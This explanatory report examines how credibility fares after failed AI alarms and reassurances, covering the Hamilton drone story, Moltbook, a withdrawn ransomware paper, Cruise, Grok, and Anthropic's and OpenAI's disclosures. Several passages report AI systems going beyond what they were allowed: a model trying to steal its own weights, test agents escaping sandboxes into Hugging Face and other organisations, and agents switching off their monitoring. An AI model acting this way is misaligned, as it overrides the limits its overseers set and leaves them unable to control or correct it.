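A claim that something has already happened can be shown to be false within a day, as Colonel Hamilton's story of the rogue drone was, while predictions about extinction may stay open for decades. He told the story in May 2023 at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, with enough detail to sound like a real test. In the story, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, so it killed the human operator who sometimes told it to hold fire. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

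The society published a summary of the talk, and the press picked it up. Channel 4 reported that an article by Vice drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. The Air Force denied the story on 2 June, a day after it broke. Hamilton retracted his account but stood by part of the claim. Navy Times (2023) quoted him as saying the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome".

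Many outlets corrected the story quickly, but not always fully. PC Gamer added an update at the top of its article but left the false headline in place. *Skynet goes rogue*, an article in the defence trade publication Defence Connect, still describes the test as real. An Instagram video repeated the claim on the day of the denial, and Tuquero (2023) fact-checked it for PolitiFact three days later in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*.

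Specialists were surprisingly kind to Hamilton. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023) reports several of their reactions. Paul Scharre, who has written books on military AI, had doubted the story from the start. He said that systems that learn by earning points do surprising things, but they usually find a loophole in the scoring and rarely turn against whoever controls them. One such system, playing Tetris, learned to pause the game just before it lost. Scharre still thought Hamilton's scenario was a good thought experiment. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, said the scenario should increase confidence in the department because it showed people were thinking about safety in advance.

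White and Eiser's plant managers got a similar reaction when they were open about a false alarm. But Horowitz was defending his own department, and a general reader who had believed the headline may have felt differently.

Hamilton's career shows no obvious damage. A January 2024 photo caption on the U.S. Air Force's *Col. Tucker Hamilton* page lists the same two posts he held when he told the story. Eddins interviewed him as an authority on AI on *At Altitude*, a podcast from the Air Force's own magazine. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that Hamilton had probably taken criticism "from all quarters", which Shanahan thought unfair.

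Shanahan believed that the story had harmed the Pentagon instead. He thought it confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, and that the retraction made no difference to them because they felt the incident could have happened. Emelia Probasco, a specialist in military AI at Georgetown University, feared that the story had complicated the department's efforts to show that it was being careful. These are informed opinions, but nobody polled the public before and after the story.

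### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans, inventing a private language and writing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI could surpass human intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had recently seen. Both men sounded more thrilled than frightened, but others took the same posts as evidence of a plot.

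*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how the story was discredited. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open and that about 17,000 human accounts were running its supposed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media showed that people could use the open database to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. Yudkowsky's institute is among the best-known organisations warning that AI could kill everyone, so Stewart was helping to expose a false alarm that seemed to support his own side.

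Li then tried to work out which agents had been acting alone. The software woke each agent at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a human was stepping in. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly and 54.8% irregularly. Li also traced six popular themes to the first agent that posted about each, and compared how common they were before and after a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours:

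| Theme | Timing of the first agent's posts | How many times rarer after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.22 |
| Agents discussing "my human" | Unclear | 3.93 |
| The crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.88 |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53 |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.48 |
| A secret language | Unclear | 1.55 |

Li concludes that humans were overwhelmingly behind the viral stories, but this correction also overclaims, because the figures can't show that much. Li treats a theme's decline after the restart as a sign that it had needed human effort. But Moltbook's own instructions had encouraged agents to write about "my human", and that theme declined more than talk of consciousness did. A theme can also decline because a fad has passed. Li had no sample of posts of known origin, and 82% of the agents had posted too rarely to classify. The evidence of human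 origin is weakest for the secret language, the theme closest to a conspiracy. Wiz and Stewart had already shown that the screenshots were no proof that machines were plotting.

The correction reached people unusually fast. The headline of Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* includes both the agents' threat of a "total purge" of humanity and experts' suspicions of a hoax. Fortune reported Karpathy's praise and his later verdict, "dumpster fire", in the same sentence. The debunking came while the site was still news, which probably helped.

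Karpathy suffered some public embarrassment. Futurism reported a backlash against people who had promoted Moltbook, and noted that Karpathy had begun to walk back his remarks, though he still insisted that nobody had ever connected so many agents before. Whether anyone trusts his judgement less as a result is unknown. Some people benefited from the overclaiming, at least for a while, when a cryptocurrency linked to the excitement rose by 1,800%.

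### Eight gangs and a percentage

The withdrawn ransomware paper is the clearest of these cases, because anyone can check the arithmetic. Siegel and colleagues counted attacks by gangs they classed as users of AI, whether or not the gang had used AI in the attack, and then wrote in their summary that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. Their figure of 2,272 attacks out of 2,811 is exactly the total for eight gangs, led by LockBit with 815 and RansomHub with 548. The result depends on eight yes-or-no judgements. If LockBit alone were misclassified, the share would fall from 81% to 52%.

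Socket, a software security company, objected that the paper neither provided a dataset nor defined "AI-enabled". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense". Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, said he laughed at the title, then harder at the method.

By then the number had been circulating for months. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) had assured security professionals that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* had reported it as fact. TechRadar later covered the withdrawal under a mocking headline, but its first article still gives the 80% figure. Readers who find that article through a search have no reason to look for the second.

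The authors conceded very little. MIT's business school replaced the paper with a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the main points were that criminals were using AI more, that somebody should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. The second point was an odd defence, because the paper had already given its own measurement to two decimal places.

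Their standing at MIT doesn't seem to have suffered. *Newsletter #61* (2025) from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research group behind the paper, covers the last quarter of 2025 and doesn't mention the withdrawal. It lists Siegel as a director and reports that he co-wrote a finalist for a best paper award, on how badly AI performs with small and noisy data. Sander Zeijlemaker, another co-author of the withdrawn paper, led a members' session on AI and cyber risk in November and is listed as a speaker in the programme for the group's members' conference, *Cybersecurity and the Next Wave of AI Systems*. However, the newsletter is for paying members, so it would be unlikely to report that any had left.

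### An experiment retold as an escape

None of those three claims began with an AI safety campaigner, but a fourth, much smaller case did. In late 2024 researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that they were going to retrain it to behave worse, and in some versions of the experiment it tried to escape. A Twitter account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, which campaigns about the risk of extinction, said that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a model). It called this a clear warning that its readers and everyone they loved might soon be dead. It did not explain that the researchers had set up the situation.

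One of the researchers tried to correct the impression, and later complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the account came close to crying wolf "reasonably often". Other readers disagreed with each other about whether it had. One pointed out that the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word, and that every short summary leaves out context. Another compared the post to drugging a man until he attacks somebody and then reporting only the attack. A third set up a prediction market on whether a randomly chosen post from the account would pass a fact-check.

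The researcher considered the account fringe and said that people often called it out. The forum's audit had included a similar appeal about StopAI, that critics not judge a whole movement by its fringe. Critics may do so anyway, since outsiders can't easily tell which accounts the movement's members take seriously.

### Who paid

The public probably trusts AI safety advocates somewhat less because of the drone, Moltbook or the ransomware figure, even though other people made those claims. Listeners may not distinguish a colonel from a campaigner when both talk about rogue AI. But nobody has measured this loss of trust, and the specialists who discussed the drone were worried about the Pentagon's reputation, not the campaigners'.

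The loss of credibility may extend even further. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, approvingly quotes a theory that once anyone can make convincing fakes with AI, the only rational response to anything online will be "bewildered disbelief". A public that responded this way would also ignore genuine reports of a dangerous system, whoever made them.

Specialists forgave Hamilton but ridiculed the ransomware paper. Hamilton was a fellow specialist who retracted within a day and had been making a point they thought sound, while Siegel defended a number that his critics could discredit. The public's reaction is harder to judge. The only evidence is indirect, such as who kept a job, and an employer may keep someone whom outsiders no longer believe. The people in the three best-known cases also held unusually secure positions. A junior researcher or small charity that made the same mistakes might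 lose funding without any journalist noticing.

Some listeners trust the speaker less without dismissing the danger. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) quotes its director, Evan Greer, as saying that nobody can really trust anything the "self-interested billionaires" of the AI industry say, but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. An executive caught exaggerating has little credibility left to lose with listeners like Greer, who still take the warning seriously.

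## What price have developers paid for reassurances that failed?

Hamilton and Siegel both seem to have kept their posts after overclaiming about AI. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits, its chief executive and eventually its business after giving a misleading account of a crash. But other developers have continued much as before after their assurances failed, so the consequences must depend on more than the failure itself.

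### The 20 feet that Cruise left out

In July 2023 Cruise ran full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "Humans are terrible drivers", which presented its driverless cars as the safer choice. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise told the public that its car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". That was true, but the car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

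The crash was only weak evidence against the advertisements, since a human driver started it and it was a single crash in a whole fleet. The false reassurance was Cruise's later account of it, which left out the worst thing its car had done.

More than a hundred Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed federal and state regulators on 3 October. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate those briefings. According to Cruise, the lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the company had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing all of it. Fortune (2024) reported that nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging aloud, because staff preferred to let the video "speak for itself". Two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss,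 according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

Cruise told journalists even less, showing them an incomplete video because it was keen to blame the human driver. "We have no obligation to share anything with the press," the company's spokesman wrote to colleagues.

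It is less clear whether anyone at Cruise set out to deceive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators at the briefings. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report didn't cover GM's internal discussions. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

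The public probably got a simpler version of this. Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, read five news stories about it and suspected that four were written by people who hadn't read the report.

The consequences came over 14 months:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Department of Motor Vehicles suspends Cruise's driverless permits in California. Two days later Cruise stops its driverless cars in every city. |
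| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to correct the software. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigns. |
| December 2023 | Cruise dismisses nine executives and lays off about 900 people, a quarter of its staff. |
| June 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500. |
| September 2024 | The federal road safety regulator fines Cruise $1.5 million. |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and enters a three-year agreement with prosecutors. |
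| December 2024 | GM stops funding the robotaxi business. |

In January 2024 Cruise said it was "profoundly remorseful" for breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public, ITS International reported in *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. By then it had no driverless cars on the road, and it never resumed its driverless taxi service.

### Was it the crash or the cover-up?

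The three penalties in the table, all for what Cruise had failed to tell regulators, totaled about $2.1 million. The company reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so neither sum could have closed the company, but losing its permits was far more serious.

The Department of Motor Vehicles said it suspended Cruise's permits because the cars weren't safe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the crash and acted 11 days after it received the full video. That timing could reflect anger at the concealment, or alarm that a car had dragged a person, which the department would have felt sooner if Cruise had been open. The department already had doubts about Cruise. In August it had told the company to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

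Uber's case is roughly comparable. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. There was no comparable dispute over whether Uber had concealed what the car did, but the state still suspended its tests, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020. A bad enough crash can therefore ruin a self-driving business without a cover-up. But Uber's cars were back on public roads, with staff at the wheel, nine months after a death, whereas the person injured in Cruise's crash survived and Cruise could fix the software fault.

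The concealment probably hurt Cruise mainly by delaying its return to the road. Regulators who no longer believed the company had little reason to take its word that the cars were ready. When GM closed the robotaxi business, it cited growing competition and the time and money that expansion would take. Some of that competition had grown while Cruise's cars were off the road.

Its main rival, Waymo, shows little sign of having suffered. In March 2024 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand into Los Angeles, and by August the company was selling more than 100,000 rides a week. The motoring organisation AAA asks American drivers every year whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. 68% said yes in January 2023 and 66% in January 2024, three months after the crash.

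This is some evidence against the worry that one developer's failed assurance will reduce trust in all the others. It isn't strong evidence, because AAA asked about the technology, not particular companies, and fear was already so high that it had limited room to rise. People in San Francisco could also take a Waymo and judge for themselves. Chatbot users can compare products too, but they can't tell from a few conversations whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

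### What xAI said about Grok

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X gave users a button for editing pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI. People soon used it to undress women and children in photographs. DW quoted a post from Grok's account that read, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The chatbot writes posts for that account, so the promise may not have come from anyone at the company.

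The next assurance definitely came from people, X's safety team. DW reported that on 14 January 2026 the team announced it had used technical means to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The restriction applied to everyone, including paying subscribers.

A week later Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, could still use Grok to make sexualised images of people. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with two batches of requests to alter pictures of people who, they told it, had not consented. The second batch began five days after they first asked the company for comment, and Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of its 43 prompts, according to the Reuters report carried by the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

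The assurance may still have been literally true. It covered "the Grok account", which answers users publicly on X, and Reuters found that this account was producing fewer such images. The reporters got theirs from the chatbot directly. According to DW, the safety team had also promised to block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Most readers presumably missed these limits, which are also absent from the headline of Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

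X and xAI neither admitted an error nor explained one, and didn't answer when Reuters asked what they had changed between the two batches. The main legal action in those weeks was a formal investigation that the European Commission opened on 26 January. British and Californian authorities had begun their own before the assurance failed. These inquiries were mainly about the images and the harm they did, so they can't be counted as penalties for the failed assurance.

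In early February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in a deal that reportedly valued it at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so an outsider might not have paid that much, but xAI had plainly avoided Cruise's fate, and Grok was still available. No regulator had to approve Grok before people could use it, whereas California could take Cruise's cars off the street with a single order.

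### Two companies that owned up

OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. Neither seems to have told the public before July 2026 that its models couldn't escape from a test. OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated" only when it announced that models had broken out of it and into Hugging Face. Anthropic had even disclosed an earlier lapse in April, in which a model gained access it wasn't supposed to have and emailed one of the company's researchers (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

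Both companies had published broader promises. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI's revised April 2025 framework required safeguards on highly capable models before deployment. An escape during a test, with limited damage, doesn't clearly break either promise. The break-ins were therefore misses, but not false reassurances in the strict sense, though they are still useful for comparison because both companies admitted them.

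OpenAI had less choice about disclosure than Anthropic did. Hugging Face had already gone to the police and announced the attack when OpenAI came forward five days later. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. Two of them hadn't noticed, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about those two. It took full responsibility and suspended any such tests that might reach the internet. The clearest false assurance was in the models' instructions, which stated that they had no internet access.

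In November, California sued OpenAI but not Anthropic. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and asked a court to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the Hugging Face hack.

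The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's description of what OpenAI sent instead, which included "self-serving blog posts". OpenAI says it has cooperated. Being less open than Anthropic may help explain why OpenAI was sued, but the two incidents also differed in other ways. OpenAI's models found their way out of a closed environment, while Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access on by mistake.

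The lawsuit also suggests that openness may carry a legal risk, which the nuclear plant experiments couldn't measure because nobody in them could use a manager's admission in court. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports as evidence, including its admission in October that agents inside the company had managed to switch off their monitoring. A company's lawyers will notice that its disclosures can be used against it.

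Admitting one incident can also make people wonder about others. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. A listener who then reads about 80 losses of control may assume the July disclosure revealed only a small part of what was being concealed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that he was glad OpenAI "chose to disclose this crime" but that the law should have required it to.

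The European Union has so far treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike, with no visible leniency for Anthropic's greater openness. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found these insufficient and formally requested more, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission would confirm only that it was still assessing the replies.

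A fine under the EU's AI Act could reach 3% of annual revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September, so its maximum fine would be nearly $2 billion, about 900 times Cruise's total fines. But the companies may never pay anything, because the Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers tests of this kind.

That revenue also shows that customers hadn't left Anthropic in large numbers two months after its disclosure, although some may have left without the total falling. Nobody appears to have measured how either disclosure affected public trust. OpenAI did change its position on regulation. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state AI safety law it had previously opposed, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

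OpenAI had also promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control. Outsiders can check this promise much more easily than a general commitment to safety, because they only have to see whether the document exists, without arguing about what an escape is or how serious it was. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing the assessments, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

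### People who said it was far off

Developers rarely reassure anyone that powerful AI is a long way off, since investors fund them in the expectation that it is near. Such reassurances usually come from academics, commentators and officials. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

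Some of the misses were large:

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

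Other assessments of forecasters are more favorable. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at a survey of forecasts for 2025 alone and judged that "for the most part, the median forecast looks pretty good". On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters did badly on one test of hacking skill, expecting 62% when AI reached 82%. But one-year forecasts are easier than longer ones, and people who answer a survey about AI progress probably follow it closely. Todd also found that most forecasters had been right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now, so reassurances that AI wouldn't transform the economy by 2026 proved correct.

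There is little sign that people who underestimated AI progress have lost credibility for it. The AI researchers' forecast of 2054 was the median answer in a survey, so it was not tied to any one researcher's reputation, and no individual stands out when nearly everyone makes the same mistake. In 2025, Marcus called a forecast that AI would soon make great progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", and he remains one of the industry's best-known critics. It is hard to know how many readers privately trust him less.

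Some forecasters have admitted their errors. Todd gave only a 7% chance that a breakthrough like the one in mathematics would happen by the end of 2027, and calls that estimate "woefully off". Robert de Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, said in August 2026 that they were now close. He adds in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that his earlier claim, which described models at the time and didn't predict how they would change, was probably true when he made it. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so the error doesn't seem to have hurt him professionally.

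Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writes that some forecasters built reputations by taking trends in AI capabilities seriously even when those trends sounded like science fiction. Nardo doubts that those reputations should extend to politics or culture, where the same people have done much worse. But people who were early and right about capabilities seem to have gained more standing than people who were late and wrong have lost, perhaps because underestimating a model's mathematical ability didn't hurt anyone.

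### What shields a reassurer

The Cruise case involved a victim, a video and a clear sequence of events, so no one could dispute what the car did once officials had seen the whole recording. Most AI failures are far more ambiguous. After the Hugging Face break-in, several experts told Booth that they couldn't judge how serious it was, because OpenAI knew but hadn't said how long the agents had been running or what instructions they had received. A company that releases few details after a failure doesn't need to deny anything, because outsiders can't agree on which assurance, if any, the failure contradicted.

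Careful wording gives a company a similar defence before anything goes wrong. X's promise about "the Grok account" and OpenAI's about deployment both left out the place where the trouble appeared. Listeners tend to remember the broad message ("they've fixed it", "they test for safety"), and the company can later point to the exact words. This defence works better in court than with the public, who may feel cheated by a statement that was technically accurate. But such wording is easy to draft, and a critic has to explain the distinction before making the complaint.

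Laws can also let a company keep a failure private. SB 53 and a similar law in New York require developers to report safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says that an earlier version would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it. If he is right, developers have helped decide which of their failures the public hears about.

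Customers can also protect a company from the consequences of a failed assurance by staying, so revenue is a poor measure of credibility. A passenger in San Francisco who no longer trusted Cruise could take a Waymo, a taxi or a bus. But a business that has built its software around one company's model would find it slow and expensive to switch, and it may not care about the assurance that failed.

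Finally, a developer that few people believe can lose little credibility, as was true of British ministers before the BSE announcement. In the earlier invented example, a firm assurance that fails is 50 times as likely to come from a careless developer as from a careful one. After such a failure, a listener who was 90% confident that the developer was careful would be only 15% confident, a fall of 75 percentage points. A listener who started at 10% would fall to 0.2%, a drop of less than 10 points. Anthropic, which has built its reputation on being the careful company, would therefore lose far more credibility than X from the same mistake.

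## Are AI developers believed when they raise the alarm themselves?

Anthropic has more credibility to lose than most AI companies, and it risked much of it in September 2026 by warning about the kind of product it sells. The warning seemed familiar to many listeners because OpenAI had announced a language model seven years earlier and then declined to release it.

### The model that OpenAI held back

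GPT-2 was a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it released only a small version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the dangers as misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and spam, and doesn't mention extinction. OpenAI admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, called the limited release an experiment, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

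OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model immediately divided researchers, with some calling it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up.

Some evidence did emerge over the next nine months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2. In one study, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked the GPT-2 articles. Terrorism researchers trained the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no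 strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI warned only that people could misuse the model, not that they would do so within nine months, and the propaganda test showed that they could. When nothing happens after such a hedged warning, listeners should trust the source only slightly less. But people now remember the episode, not quite accurately, as the time OpenAI called a feeble chatbot too dangerous to release, and it has become the standard example of an AI company crying wolf.

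OpenAI's threshold is easier to criticise. OpenAI withheld a model that several other groups could soon reproduce, so it gained a short delay at most. It also seemed to change its mind. In November it wrote of its "original staged release plan", but in February it had announced no stages and had promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. It added the stages in May. Anyone who took the first announcement literally saw a company withhold a dangerous model and then release it later that year.

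The GPT-2 announcement warned of real dangers, but it did so early. According to Millar, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around its safeguards to run misinformation campaigns and cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, had by then helped to found Anthropic.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they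 stopped. The posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at "more than 10%", which many people have since rounded down to 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the current risks low.

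On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His plan had three steps: give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, have companies agree on common standards and limits, and have the government regulate. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, noted that the second and third steps were requests to others. Only the first committed Anthropic to anything, which was to give the evaluators a desk, a badge and a laptop.

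Competitors quickly agreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that pacing didn't mean stopping, but that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be", ABC7 reported. Elon Musk said that when so many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them."

Politicians mostly responded predictably, and their responses don't show that any of them changed their minds about the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for safeguards, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he argued that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity. Trump and Sacks dismissed the warnings, but on 29 September Trump met AI executives, including Amodei, at the White House and held a press briefing with them.

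Amodei published a second essay in November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing in general, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

### Reasons to discount them

The most common objection is that warning about AI's dangers helps developers sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a company worth a trillion dollars has to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Serazio adds that if AI can do that, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." Jones calls this "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that makes a product look impressive.

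Serazio thinks warnings can work as advertising even when the risks are real, whether or not the speaker intends it, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. This makes his argument hard to refute. But if true and false warnings would be equally effective advertising, a warning's effectiveness as advertising is no evidence that it is false.

Serazio's own research also raises a difficulty for the argument that fear sells chatbots. He studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with companies promoting AI as a way to organise a book club or help write a child's fan letter. Fear may work better on investors, who care more about how powerful the technology will become. This version of the argument is more plausible because both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares.

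Other critics think the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI does now. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside present dangers, such as military systems "already used to kill people". Amodei's essay opens with a list of risks that includes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, so he wasn't talking only about extinction. But the list leaves out military use, copyright and the environmental impact of data centres, which are more awkward subjects for an AI company.

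Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the idea that the public can only worry about one thing at a time. Shoker could still be right about journalists and lawmakers, who have to divide limited time between issues, while survey respondents can say they are worried about both.

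The last common suspicion is that the companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Jones worries about laws that raise costs for smaller rivals. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, thinks the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everybody to slow down.

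Karpf's point matters because the effects of a slowdown depend heavily on who joins it. A leading company that slows down alone will soon lose its lead, but if all the companies slow down together, it keeps its lead and spends less to defend it. Amodei asked for a joint slowdown. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

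### Alexander's reply

Alexander considers all these stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons. The first is that experts without a company to promote are just as worried. The 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey were mostly academics, and 72% of them wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for helping to invent modern AI, became a campaigner in 2023. So did Geoffrey Hinton, though he is a weaker example because he had worked for Google until that year. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

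This is the best of the three replies because a listener can use it without deciding whether Amodei is honest. The listener can ignore everyone who sells AI and ask what the remaining experts think. Those experts might be wrong, and academics who study AI may also favor claims that make their subject seem important. But a motive to raise Anthropic's share price can't explain why a professor with no Anthropic shares agrees with Amodei.

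Alexander's second reply is about the leaders' history. Amodei took part in a debate about superintelligence and human survival in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he hoped competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race.

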